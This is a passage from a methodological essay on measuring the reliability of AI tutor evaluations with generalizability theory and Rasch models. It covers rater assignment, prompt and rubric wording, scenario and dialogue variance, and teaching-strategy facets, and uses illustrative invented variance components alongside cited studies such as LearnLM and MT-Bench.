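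If the two groups were samples from one universe of raters, individual tastes should mostly have cancelled out within each group. With the invented variance components, 189 raters' average opinion of a model would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02 points. This is a rough guide, because the arena collected preferences rather than scores and each role-player took part in only about seven match-ups. Still, chance differences in taste are an unlikely explanation.

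More plausibly, the groups represent two universes. Both consisted of educators and pedagogy experts, so the difference probably lies in what they did. Role-players had just acted as the student with each tutor. Reviewers had read both conversations and filled in a 25-item rubric on good teaching before choosing between them, which may have drawn their attention to faults that a learner would forgive. Role-players also said in which conversation they were better able to achieve their goal, whereas reviewers said which tutor better helped the student achieve it. The LearnLM Team attributes the gap to a conflict between what students find immediately helpful and what is good teaching. That may be right, but the design can't separate this explanation from the effects of the rubric and the wording. To do so, the same people would have to take both roles and answer the same question, without filling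 in the rubric first.

Until someone does that, it is best to treat the rater's role as a fixed facet with two levels and report the two rankings separately. The rankings could disagree even if each had a generalizability coefficient close to 1. Averaging them would give a score for an equal mix of role-players and reviewers, which is of little use. A company worried that learners will abandon its tutor needs the role-players' ranking, and a school choosing a tutor for its teaching needs the reviewers'. Actual learners may be a third universe, since the people in the first stage were educators pretending to be learners. The gap isn't inevitable, since real learners and expert raters gave broadly similar verdicts on the two tutors in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*.

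Mistakes that all raters share are harder to detect. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems*, a study of classroom observation, distinguishes consistency, which is agreement among raters, from accuracy, which is agreement with the score that perfect use of the rubric would produce. Teachers spent years as pupils watching other teachers and may have picked up the same misconceptions. If every teacher on a tutoring panel mistakes a friendly tone for good guidance, friendly models will get higher universe scores, and adding teachers who make the same mistake will only make the mistaken ranking look more dependable.

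One remedy is to compare raters' scores with "master scores" that the rubric's developers assigned to a few test videos. But *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* found that a rater's error varies so much from one video to the next that a few videos aren't enough to measure it precisely. A short qualifying test for tutoring raters may well have the same weakness.

### Who rates which model

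So far every rater has scored every model. When that is impractical, how organizers assign raters can change the reliability coefficient a great deal, sometimes in the wrong direction.

Suppose a different rater scores each of the five models, rating all ten of its dialogues. The rater's severity and opinion of the model then affect all ten scores, so an analysis of the fifty ratings would count both effects as differences between models. The apparent universe-score variance would be .20 + .30 + .10 = .60, and the apparent error would be (.25 + .05 + .90)/10 = .12, which gives a coefficient of .60/.72 = .83. But only .20 of the .72 comes from the models, so the true coefficient is .28.

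If each of the fifty dialogues instead has a different rater, the raters' severity and their opinions of the models vary from one dialogue to the next, so the analysis correctly counts them as error. The coefficient is .20/(.20 + .16) = .56. The change has doubled the true reliability without adding any ratings, but an organizer who looked only at the reported coefficients would see a fall from .83 to .56.

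Something like this may have happened in a teacher-training program in Argentina. In *The reliability of classroom observations and student surveys in non-research settings*, Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero (2025) found that the reliability of observations ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, depending mostly on how the program assigned raters to teachers. During practice teaching, each teacher was observed in two lessons, with one observer per lesson. The generalizability coefficient was 0.79 when the same peer observed both lessons and 0.53 to 0.55 when the same coach did. When a different peer observed each lesson, it was 0.44 in one year and 0.64 in the next.

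This pattern could appear even if peers were no better judges than coaches. Each coach observed several teachers, and the researchers analyzed each coach's teachers separately, so the coach's severity was the same for all of them and didn't affect comparisons between them. Peers didn't observe several teachers, so a peer's severity would have looked like a quality of the teacher when the same peer saw both lessons, and would have counted as error when two different peers saw them. The study can't confirm this explanation because it had only one rater per lesson, which isn't enough to estimate severity.

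In a revision of the paper, Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero (2026) widened the range to between 0 and .75 and gave more weight to the setting, because coefficients were lower and more variable in practice teaching than in the school year. The order of the three arrangements stayed the same. Logistics, not random assignment, determined who observed whom, so the groups of teachers may also have differed. A tutoring panel can avoid this problem by assigning dialogues to raters at random and making sure that no model's score depends on a single rater, the way a teacher's does when the school principal is the only observer.

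### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory measures how much raters vary but doesn't by itself correct anyone's score. The main alternative, the many-facet Rasch model, estimates the severity of each individual rater and adjusts for it. Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, applied it to 249 exchanges between students on a C++ course and CodeHelp, a tutor based on a language model. Each exchange was one question and one reply. Two experts judged every reply on five criteria, which the researchers reduced to yes or no, for 2,490 judgments in all. Their preferred version of the model is

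log-odds of a yes = θᵢ − bⱼ − sᵣ + γⱼvᵢ

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no, so 0 means a 50% probability of a yes and 1 means about 73%. θᵢ is the quality of reply i, bⱼ is the difficulty of criterion j, and sᵣ is the severity of rater r. The last term accounts for whether the student's question supplied enough information. In that term, vᵢ is 1 if it did and 0 if not, and γⱼ is the effect of this on criterion j.

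The two experts had nearly equal estimated severities, at −0.036 and +0.036. A reply with an even chance of a yes overall would have a 51% chance with one expert and a 49% chance with the other. Their raw rates of yes were also close, at 64% and 63%. When a question supplied enough information, the chance of a yes seemed to rise by 4 to 8 percentage points, but this estimate is very uncertain because only about 5% of the questions lacked enough information.

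The difficulty estimates are less convincing. Shin and colleagues conclude that identifying and locating the student's mistake were the hardest criteria, with difficulties of about 1.5, while providing relevant guidance was close to 0. But the experts said yes to guidance only about 40% of the time, and to identifying and locating the mistake about 50%. When both raters judge every reply on every criterion, the criterion with the fewest yeses should come out as the hardest in a Rasch model, or very nearly the hardest. The published difficulties therefore don't fit the published ratings, and it would be unwise to redesign a tutor based on these difficulty estimates.

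Experts with similar severity can still disagree about individual replies. Their percent agreement was fairly high, but Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected index for two raters, was only low to moderate. Shin and colleagues attribute this gap to the uneven split between yes and no ratings. For accuracy of guidance, the experts said yes 89% and 88% of the time, so they would agree on 80% of replies by chance. If they had agreed on 85%, kappa would be only .26.

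This version of the model may also leave out some of the disagreement. One expert said yes more often on locating the mistake (54% against 48%) and less often on the correctness of the next step (83% against 87%), but a single severity per rater averages over such differences. A model of this form that compared several tutors would also have no term for a rater who favors one of them. Researchers can choose to add interaction terms, whereas the usual generalizability analysis of a crossed panel estimates mr and pr by default.

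In return, the Rasch model can correct for an unlucky assignment of dialogues to raters. If Model A's dialogues went mostly to Rater 2, it would raise Model A's estimate to compensate, provided that the raters had scored enough of the same dialogues to compare their severity. It also works better for scores near the top of a scale. Going from 95% yes to 98% is about as large a step in log-odds as going from 50% to 72%, so a real difference between two excellent tutors remains visible.

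However, precise severity estimates for two experts give very little information about how much a third would differ. Someone planning next year's panel needs to know how much raters vary in general, which a variance component estimates. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* makes a similar distinction between the two traditions. Rasch-type models often describe rater effects in the data at hand more fully, while generalizability studies focus more on planning future data collection. Researchers with a large panel have good reason to use both.

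The basic Rasch model has no parameter for a rater's inconsistency, although analysts routinely check how well each rater's scores fit the model and can spot erratic raters that way. The hierarchical rater model that Hardy fitted to the classroom ratings estimates inconsistency directly, along with each rater's bias. Bias is how far the rater's scores tend to fall above or below the estimated true score, and inconsistency is how widely the scores spread around that point. Hardy also let the bias differ between Black and White teachers, and found racial biases in both human and model raters. On a tutoring panel, a statistical adjustment can correct for a rater who is strict but steady, while an erratic rater needs more training or has to be replaced.

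## Prompt effects

In work on language models, "prompt" can mean almost any text written to get a response. A tutoring panel depends on three such texts: the scenario, the system instruction given to the model, and the rating instruction, which tells the judges what to look for. Studies often merge them, but each is a separate facet because it could have been written differently without changing the others.

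| Text | If its own variance component is large | If its interaction with the model is large |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Some scenarios bring lower ratings for every model | The models change places from scenario to scenario |
| Wording of the system instruction | Some wordings get better tutoring from every model | The models change places when someone rephrases the instruction |
| Wording of the rating instruction | Some wordings draw higher ratings for every model | The models change places when raters answer a differently worded statement |

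In the invented panel, each scenario has its own system instruction, so the scenario and model × scenario components include any effect of the instruction's wording. All three raters respond to the same statement about discovering mistakes, so the rating instruction is a hidden facet.

Pairing each scenario with its own instructions does little harm to the ranking. Suppose .08 of the .25 for model × scenario comes from models reacting differently to the wording of the instructions. Over ten scenarios with ten instructions, that part averages out along with the rest. A company that used one system instruction for all ten scenarios would lose this averaging, because a model that happened to suit the wording would gain in every dialogue. The .08 would then appear as a difference between models and raise the estimated generalizability coefficient from .69 to .78. The coefficient for conclusions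 about models under other wordings would actually be .56.

Investigators also have to decide what counts as a rewording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* advises fixing the rubric first and then varying only incidental features, such as the order of the descriptors, the role assigned to the rater and the output format. Two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent. A version that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Messing is stricter and also holds the answer format constant, since changing it can alter what the score measures. For system instructions, deleting the threats to fire the tutor from the vowel-counting scenario is plausibly a rewording, whereas telling the tutor to explain instead of asking questions changes the teaching strategy.

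### Why scenarios often matter more than raters

When people take performance tests, their ranking usually depends heavily on the tasks they happen to get. Brennan found a large person × task component in almost all the published assessments he reviewed, while the rater components were often small. The Californian science assessment is a clear case:

| Component | One task, one rater | Five tasks, three raters | Ten tasks, one rater |
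|---|---|---|---|
| Student | .298 | .298 | .298 |
| Task | .092 | .018 | .009 |
| Rater | .003 | .001 | .003 |
| Student × task | .493 | .099 | .049 |
| Student × rater | .000 | .000 | .000 |
| Task × rater | .002 | .000 | .000 |
| Residual | .148 | .010 | .015 |
| Eρ² | .32 | .73 | .82 |

With five tasks and three raters, the student × task interaction accounts for .099 of the relative error of .109. Adding raters could remove at most the other .010, which would raise Eρ² from .73 to .75. Doubling the tasks halves the student × task term, so ten tasks give a higher Eρ² even with one rater.

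As in the invented panel, using a correlation between raters to measure reliability would mistake luck with tasks for reliability. For a single task, the correlation should be about (.298 + .493)/.939 = .84, while the reliability of one rating across tasks is only .32.

Ignoring the choice of task can reverse which of two kinds of task has the more reliable ratings. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* analyzed 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese, who each narrated two stories from pictures and answered two emails. For the two human raters, the reliability of a single rating was .75 for stories and .85 for emails when the task was treated as fixed. When it was treated as random, these fell to .57 and .54, making emails slightly less reliable than stories. The person × task component was .093 for stories and .297 for emails,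 so a learner's standing depended much more on which email they answered than on which story they narrated.

The study's overall coefficients, .81 for human raters and .71 for AI raters, apply to two raters and four tasks, two of each type. Both groups rated the same tasks, so the gap comes from how they rated. The AI raters' residual was more than four times the human raters' (.311 versus .068 for stories and .396 versus .088 for emails), and their person × task components were also larger. The seven AI raters were models from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, all now old. Thirty learners is also a small sample for these estimates. The effect of fixing the task follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on the age of the models.

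Better training and clearer rubrics can make raters more alike, but Brennan points out that there is no comparable remedy for tasks. An investigator can shrink the interaction by making the tasks more similar, but this narrows the universe. If all ten scenarios in the invented panel involved a program that miscounts letters, the models would probably rank in the same order on every scenario and Eρ² would rise, but the scores would only measure help with one kind of programming error.

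A large variance component may also add little error, because it is divided by the number of scenarios. In Anand's data for MT-Bench, the component for systems was .044 and the system × question component was .286, more than six times as large. The single-judge ceiling of .60 implies a system × judge component of only about .029. With one judge, the two interactions would contribute equal error at about ten questions. MT-Bench has eighty, so the judge contributes roughly eight times as much error as the questions. In the invented panel, too, the raters' opinions of the models add slightly more error than the choice of scenarios.

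Raters can be the largest source of variance even when there are few items, if most items are easy to judge. Messing studied a safety benchmark in which 94% of the responses were clearly safe and the judges disagreed about the rest. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's overall result, and the interaction between judge and item accounted for 16.7%. Tutoring seems more like the science assessment because performance varies with the subject and the learner, but tutoring raters agree much less than the science raters did. Both interactions could therefore be large, and a pilot study has to measure them.

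### What a dialogue adds

A tutoring scenario is the same for every model only until the model's first reply, whereas an exam gives every student the same task throughout. The models in *LearnLM* received the same system instruction, study material and opening message, but after that the person playing the learner responded to whatever the tutor had written. For example, if the learner needs help with a program that counts consonants, one model might ask which characters the program should count, which makes the learner think about punctuation, while another might paste in corrected code, which leads the learner to say thanks and end the lesson.

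Some of that difference belongs in the score, since a good tutor gets useful answers out of a reluctant learner, and some is luck. Scripting the learner's turns in advance would remove the luck, but the learner's replies would then not respond to what the tutor actually asked.

Each dialogue belongs to one model and one scenario, so dialogues are nested in model–scenario pairs. The equation for a rating needs another term, d:mp, for how far one dialogue differs from the average dialogue between that model and a learner in that scenario. With n_d dialogues per pair, relative error becomes

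σ²(δ) = σ²(mp)/n_p + σ²(d:mp)/(n_p × n_d) + σ²(mr)/n_r + σ²(e)/(n_p × n_d × n_r)

The last term assumes that a rater's unexplained reactions are specific to each dialogue. A rater who consistently dislikes how Model B handles scenario 7 would add error that more dialogues don't reduce.

With one dialogue per pair, as in the running example, the first two terms have the same divisor, and the .25 is their sum.

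The role-player is one of at least two things that make dialogues differ. Given the same persona, one person might give up after two hints, making a patient tutor look ineffective, while another might persevere. Experts in *LearnLM* judged that the "learner" had followed the scenario in 93.2% of the transcripts, but the instructions still leave role-players plenty of freedom. If one person plays all the learners, the role-player becomes a hidden facet, and any model that suits this person has an advantage in every scenario. If the same person plays a scenario with both models in a comparison, the person's general habits affect both models and largely cancel out, but a preference for one tutor does not.

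The sampling run is the other source of variation. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can reply differently to the same message, and one different reply affects the rest of a dialogue. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured this variation for single responses. Repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in the originality of ideas and 34% of the variance in their number. With only one sample per condition, researchers can mistake this variation for an effect of the model or the prompt.

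Research on students suggests that the chance part could be larger. Brennan summarizes three studies in which students did science tasks on more than one occasion. The student × task × occasion component was usually much larger than student × task, while student × occasion was small. Students did about equally well overall each time, but the tasks they did well on changed. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI tutors show the same pattern.

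The split of the .25 doesn't matter for ranking models across new scenarios. Suppose .10 comes from models consistently doing better or worse on particular scenarios and .15 from chance variation between dialogues. Ten scenarios with three dialogues each reduce the sum to .015, while thirty scenarios with one dialogue each reduce it to .008. For a fixed number of dialogues, adding scenarios is never worse than repeating them, because it reduces both parts.

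The split does matter to the school whose course consists of only those ten exercises. When the scenarios are fixed, a model's lasting advantage in one of them is part of its universe score, but a lucky dialogue is still error. The coefficient for this school is .69 if the whole .25 is chance, .73 if .10 is lasting and .15 is chance, and .78 if none of it is chance. The school can't find out which figure applies until someone repeats some of the dialogues. To separate the effect of the role-player from that of the sampling run, the same person would have to play the same scenario with the same model more than once.

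### The LearnLM evaluation as a design

The December 2024 evaluation in *LearnLM* is large enough to separate many of these effects. Its 2,360 conversations form 1,180 pairs, each comparing LearnLM with one of three competitors. The 49 scenarios average about 24 pairs each, or eight per competitor, although the role-players chose their own scenarios and probably didn't choose them all equally often.

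The experts produced 10,192 assessments, with about three experts per pair of conversations. That is between eight and nine assessments per pair, which would be consistent with each expert rating both conversations and then comparing them.

For the ratings of individual tutors, the LearnLM Team fitted a regression of this form:

rating = model's average + participant + scenario + residual

The participant here is the expert giving the rating. The regression estimates how much experts vary in severity, how much scenarios vary in difficulty, and an average for each model. It has no terms for model × scenario, model × rater, scenario × rater, the dialogue, or the person playing the learner. These effects all go into the residual, although the team could have used the repeated conversations to estimate several of them separately.

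Omitting the model × scenario interaction from a regression probably changes the models' average ratings little, but it can make them look more precise than they are. If two models each have eight dialogues per scenario, 49 scenarios and three ratings per dialogue, each model has 1,176 ratings. With the invented split of .10 and .15, the interaction adds .10/49 = .0020 to the error variance of each average. A regression that leaves the interaction in the residual treats it as independent from one rating to the next, so it adds only .10/1,176 = .0001. Leaving aside the raters' opinions of models and scenarios, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two models should be about 0.16 points, but the regression would give about 0.09. The narrower margin is appropriate only for conclusions about those 49 scenarios.

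The analysis of the direct comparisons is sounder. When an expert rates how much better one tutor was than the other, the scenario's general difficulty and the expert's general severity cancel out. Any remaining variation across scenarios in the preference for LearnLM over GPT-4o is the model × scenario interaction for those two models, so a random effect for scenario in a regression on preferences captures it. A random effect for participant captures the experts' differing opinions of the two models. This works fully only if the team analyzed each pair of models separately, which its description does not make clear. Even then, the regression treats three experts who read the same pair of transcripts as if they had read three different pairs. LearnLM's average lead in preference was 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro, so underestimating the error matters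 more for the last two leads.

Smaller studies sometimes leave the scenario out of the analysis. In *ConvoLearn* (2026), 31 teachers rated blinded dialogues, based on 72 questions, between three models and a simulated student. The regression had a random effect for the teacher but none for the question or the dialogue. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.27 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a five-point scale (p = .025). Ignoring the interaction between model and question overstates the certainty of such a result, while leaving the questions' difficulty in the residual understates it. The two errors may roughly cancel, but with a p-value this close to .05, it would be better to estimate both effects.

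*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of AI counseling, uses a better model for its expert ratings, with random effects for both evaluator and transcript. The transcript effect combines everything that makes one conversation differ from another, including chance. It can't identify why conversations differ, but it prevents several ratings of one transcript from counting as evidence about several conversations.

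### The wording of the rating instruction

Most assessments use a single rubric, so the effect of its wording can't be estimated. Studies with language models as raters can easily vary the wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* describes this design using simulated data. Three models rate 120 learners' requests under four versions of the rating instruction, five times each, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The object of measurement is the response.

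| Component | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1.089 | Some requests are better than others |
| Wording | .053 | Some wordings produce higher ratings |
| Rating model | .077 | Some models rate more generously |
| Response × wording | .052 | The order of the responses changes with the wording |
| Response × rating model | .154 | The order changes with the rating model |
| Wording × rating model | .009 | A wording makes some models more generous than others |
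| Three-way interaction | .072 | The order changes with the combination of wording and model |
| Run and residual | .108 | The same model, asked again, gives another rating |

Krippendorff's alpha between the five runs was at least .91 for every combination of wording and model, but the generalizability coefficient for a single rating was .74. The runs agreed so well because they shared the same wording and model, and therefore the same bias for or against a particular response. The average rating on the 0 to 5 scale ranged from 2.47 to 3.04 across the four wordings, which would matter to anyone using a pass mark.

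The tutorial's author chose the underlying variances, so they are not evidence of how large such effects are in practice. The estimates do show that a variance component is hard to estimate from a few levels. The 95% interval for wording runs from .016 to .996, and the tutorial recommends six to ten wordings instead of four.

Real data suggest that rewording a prompt often has a small effect on average but affects some raters much more than others. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three common prompt styles for language-model raters and found that style and its interactions with the model contributed little variance compared with other sources. In Messing's safety benchmark, wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater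 Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave two 2024 models extra context and three sample essays for scoring students' writing. On word-choice scores, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from .45 to .55 for GPT-4o and fell from .55 to .51 for Llama 3.1.

Changing the whole rating procedure can have a much larger effect than rewording a prompt. Anand scored answers to the same MT-Bench questions with a general rubric and with the benchmark's own, which has a ten-point scale and supplies reference answers for some subjects. With the benchmark's rubric, the share of variance due to the system rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the number of judges needed for an Eρ² of .80 with thirty questions fell from 18 to 3. This is a reason to improve a rubric before paying for more raters.

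How far this applies to teachers is uncertain. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that more specific instructions make human raters more accurate, but they kept the human rubric unchanged. A tutoring panel could test the effect of wording with little extra work by preparing two equivalent versions of each statement. Every rater would use one version for half of the dialogues and the other for the rest, with each model equally represented in both halves. If each rater used only one version, the panel could not separate the effect of wording from the rater's severity.

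### The wording of the system instruction

Models can respond differently to two wordings that people understand the same way. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), all five annotators understood a positive request for an exact number of words and one phrased as an exclusion to require the same thing, but the models complied with the exclusion 12.2 percentage points less often. The ranking of the models also changed with the wording, which is a model × wording interaction. System instructions for tutors contain many prohibitions, such as not giving away the answer, so their phrasing may matter in the same way.

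Prompt wording has effects beyond sampling noise. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeated answers to one wording of a question with answers to several equivalent wordings. Rewording the question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating it did, in all but one setting, where the model answered only about 1% of questions correctly. Repeating a dialogue under one system instruction therefore overstates how consistently a tutor will behave when a teacher phrases the instruction differently.

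The size of the prompt effect depends on what the study measures. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings, and all the wording terms together accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. In the study of creative tasks, the prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality, nearly as much as the choice of model, but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Tutoring quality is probably more like originality, since an instruction can affect tone, length and what the tutor asks next.

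A study should state whether its object of measurement is a model or a model with a particular instruction. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. Differences between configurations of the same model made up 55.7% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench, 26.1% on Arena-Hard, and none on the questions selected for separating systems. When the model alone is the object of measurement, the single-judge ceiling on MT-Bench falls from .60 to .40. A school buying a finished tutor can treat the model and its instruction as one object, but a developer choosing a model before writing the instruction needs the lower figure.

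*LLM Prompt Evaluation for Educational Applications* (Holmes, Coscia and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompts for writing follow-up questions to learners reading a textbook. Eight judges chose between pairs of questions, and the best prompt had an estimated 81% to 100% chance of beating each of the others. All the questions came from one model, Llama 3, so the study can't show whether the same prompt would be best for another model. The prompts also differed in both teaching strategy and wording, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

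## Teaching strategy effects

A teaching strategy is a general way of helping a learner, such as guiding by questions, explaining directly or working through an example. The *instructed strategy* is the one the system instruction tells the model to use. The *enacted strategy* is the one the model uses, as judged by a person coding the transcript. They often differ. For example, a model told to teach only by asking questions may switch to another strategy after the learner types "idk" twice. A model given no instructed strategy still has an enacted one.

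In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) coded the teaching strategy used in 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university AI course. They sorted the replies into five levels by how directly each one helped with the task. More than 95% were at the explaining and solving levels.

An experimenter can assign only the instructed strategy, because the enacted strategy develops during the dialogue. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey, describes tutoring as a loop in which the tutor estimates what the learner knows, chooses an action, and gets new evidence from the learner's reply. The enacted strategy therefore depends partly on the learner. If dialogues with a lot of explaining get low ratings, the explaining may have lowered the ratings, or the learner's difficulties may have led to both the explaining and the low ratings.

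Some evaluations record how well the strategy a tutor uses matches the one it was assigned. In *ExplainRoute* (2026), an audit of programming tutors that should not give answers away, an automated judge scores adherence to the assigned strategy separately from four other qualities, such as whether the reply leaks the solution. Scoring adherence requires giving the judge the assigned strategy, which could also influence its other four scores. A second judge without that information could score those four qualities instead.

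### Adjusting for what the tutor did

Analysts can remove part of the quality that the panel set out to measure if they try to make the comparison fairer by comparing models only where they taught in the same way, or by using a regression to adjust for the teaching strategy each model used.

Suppose all ten scenarios instruct the tutor to use guiding questions. Model A does so in eight scenarios and gives the solution away in two, while Model E does so in three and gives the solution away in seven. For both models, dialogues with guiding questions average a rating of 4.4, and dialogues that give the solution away average 2.4. Model A therefore averages 4.0 overall and Model E averages 3.0. This difference disappears in a regression that adjusts for the strategy used in each dialogue, but Model E is still the weaker tutor because it gives the solution away more often.

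In some rubrics, the overlap is even more direct. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) adds up four ratings of each reply, including one for explanatory guidance. A reply that explains earns part of its score by definition, so adjusting for explanation would remove points that the rubric is designed to award.

An adjusted comparison can help explain a ranking. If the gap between A and E disappears after adjustment, a developer knows to work on E's habit of giving answers. But the adjusted comparison shouldn't replace the unadjusted ranking. From here on, "strategy" means the instructed strategy.

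### Strategy as a fourth source of variation

Adding strategy (s) makes the design m × s × p × r, in which every model uses every strategy in every scenario and every rater scores every dialogue. A rating now has four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and a residual. The main effect s is large if one strategy gets better ratings whichever model uses it. The interaction ms is large if the ranking of the models changes with the strategy, for instance because Model B asks good questions but explains badly.

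If the strategies are random, relative error, which again contains only the terms that include the model, is

σ²(δ) = σ²(ms)/n_s + σ²(mp)/n_p + σ²(mr)/n_r + σ²(msp)/(n_s × n_p) + σ²(msr)/(n_s × n_r) + σ²(mpr)/(n_p × n_r) + σ²(e)/(n_s × n_p × n_r)

where n_s is the number of strategies.

Now suppose that the ten scenarios in the running example had different system instructions but shared one strategy, telling the models to guide by questions. Strategy is then a hidden facet, and the variance component of .20 for models is σ²(m) + σ²(ms). Suppose .12 of it comes from differences in how well the models tutor across strategies, and .08 from differences in how well they suit this one. We can't separate these two parts using the 150 ratings. The other six terms still add up to .088.

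A school that will only ever use guiding questions can treat the strategy as fixed. With a fixed facet, a model's universe score is its average over the strategies in the study, and the universe-score variance is

σ²(m) + σ²(ms)/n_s = .12 + .08/1 = .20

This gives the familiar Eρ² of .20/.288 = .69. A company that wants to know which model tutors best in general has to treat the strategy as random, and the .08 becomes error:

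Eρ² = .12 / (.12 + .08 + .088) = .42

The two coefficients use the same ratings and have the same denominator. They differ only in whether the .08 counts as universe-score variance or as error. The second coefficient counts it as error, so with one strategy it cannot exceed .12/.20 = .60, however many raters and scenarios are added.

Adding strategies does help. The next table assumes three raters, and that the models' interactions with scenarios and raters stay the same whatever the strategy:

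| Strategies, each used in all ten scenarios | Dialogues | Eρ², strategies random | Upper limit if random | Eρ², strategies fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | .42 | .60 | .69 |
| 2 | 100 | .51 | .75 | .69 |
| 4 | 200 | .58 | .86 | .68 |

The last column hardly changes, even though error falls from .088 to .066. With more strategies, each model's strengths and weaknesses average out, so the models' universe scores move closer together about as fast as the error shrinks. The three coefficients in that column also describe three different scores, none of which is an improved version of another.

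### Choosing between fixed and random

In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang work through the same choice with writing assessment. Two raters scored 419 school texts on eight scales, such as vocabulary and punctuation. The dependability coefficient was .89 with random scales and .95 with fixed ones. The higher figure is right if the eight scales cover everything that matters about a text. But second-language teachers might have written quite different scales, with more about grammar, and if the claim is about writing in general, the eight look more like a sample. Huebner and colleagues warn against fixing a facet just to raise reliability.

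Teaching strategies could be treated as fixed, because people choose them deliberately from a short list of familiar names, and two strategies picked this way are a poor sample of any larger set. They could also be treated as random, because a tutor in use will receive instructions that the panel never tried, many of them mixtures of strategies. *Knowledge without Wisdom*, which used three prompt styles for language models that rate lessons, treated the styles as random to support conclusions about prompting in general.

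A tutoring panel with two or three strategies should probably treat them as fixed and name them wherever it reports the ranking. Such a panel can support the claim that a tutor is "best at guiding by questions", but calling it the "best tutor" requires the lower coefficient, which comes from treating strategies as random, and some argument that the strategies tested represent the rest.

Even with the strategies fixed, an average over questions and explanations may suit nobody. In the running example, the correlation between models' universe scores under two different strategies would be .12/.20 = .60, so the model that questions best could easily be mediocre at explaining. Multivariate generalizability theory keeps a separate score for each level of a fixed facet and estimates how those scores correlate once error is removed. In the writing data, two of the scales correlated perfectly, while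 another correlated only .57 to .65 with the other seven. A panel could use this method to report one ranking per strategy, or it could weight the strategies, for example 80% questions and 20% explanations for a school that explains in one lesson out of five.

### Ranking strategies, or pairs

The object of measurement can be the teaching strategy instead of the model. Someone writing guidance for teachers, for example, may want to know whether guiding by questions works better than explaining, whichever model does the tutoring. Models are then a facet, and σ²(ms) again counts as error, this time divided by the number of models.

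With the invented value of .08 for the strategy-by-model variance, the difference between two strategies tried on a single model has a standard error of √(2 × .08) = .40 points from this source alone. Using five models reduces it to .18. A study with one model can therefore find a 0.4-point advantage that is real for that model but doesn't hold for models in general. With only two or three strategies, reporting the differences between them in scale points is also better than reporting a reliability coefficient.

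A school buying a finished tutor is choosing a model and its instruction as a pair, so the universe-score variance is σ²(m) + σ²(s) + σ²(ms), the variance from models, instructions and their interaction. A high generalizability coefficient for these pairs doesn't show whether the differences between tutors come from the model or the instruction. If the school later changes the instruction, the tutors may rank differently.

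### When each scenario has its own strategy

Estimating strategy effects requires a design in which strategy varies independently of everything else, which most tutoring panels lack. If each scenario comes with its own system instruction, as in *LearnLM*, strategy and scenario change together. The apparent scenario component then contains σ²(p) + σ²(s) + σ²(sp), and the apparent model × scenario component contains σ²(mp) + σ²(ms) + σ²(msp).

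This arrangement can make rankings of models more reliable. Suppose five of the ten scenarios in the running example asked for questions and the other five for explanations. The generalizability coefficient for tutoring in general would rise from .42 to about .48 with no extra dialogues, because differences in how well each model handles the two strategies would partly average out.

A design that gives each scenario only one strategy is nearly useless for comparing the strategies themselves. The five question scenarios and the five explanation scenarios involve different learners' problems, and differences in difficulty alone give the comparison a standard error of about 0.24 points. Scenario writers also tend to ask for questions when the learner can probably answer them, which biases the comparison. Adding scenarios would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

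The remedy is to run the same learner's problem under more than one strategy. This is also the only way to explain Model B's rating of 3 in scenario 7.

### When each template has its own strategy

The tournament that Holmes and colleagues ran between six prompts for follow-up questions avoided this problem but had another. Judges compared questions written for the same learner's reply, drawn from 120 real exchanges, so scenario was not the difficulty. Each template, however, had its own strategy, its own wording and its own prompting techniques:

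| Template | Teaching idea | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Reader Coach | Reflect on how one reads | Persona, limits on scope |
| Scaffolding Expert | Support just beyond what the learner can do | Three-step analysis before replying, limits on scope |
| Baseline | Engage with the text at several levels of thinking | Persona, limits on scope, topic check |
| Socratic Guide | Critical thinking through questions | Persona, limits on scope |
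| Connection Builder | Link ideas to each other and to experience | Limits on scope, several types of connection |
| Comprehension Monitor | Monitor one's own understanding | Structured analysis, limits on scope |

The Strategic Reader Coach won, and Holmes and colleagues attribute much of its success to its combination of a persona with limits on scope. But the Socratic Guide used the same two techniques and lost to the Baseline, with an estimated 15% chance of winning, so the combination can't be the whole explanation. The teaching idea or some phrase in the template may have made the difference, but nobody can tell which because each strategy had only one template.

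The rubric is another possible cause. It favored questions that made learners reflect on their reading strategies, and the winning template included the instruction to "prompt the user to reflect on their reading strategy". None of the other descriptions match the rubric as closely. All eight judges were also members of the team that developed the reading software.

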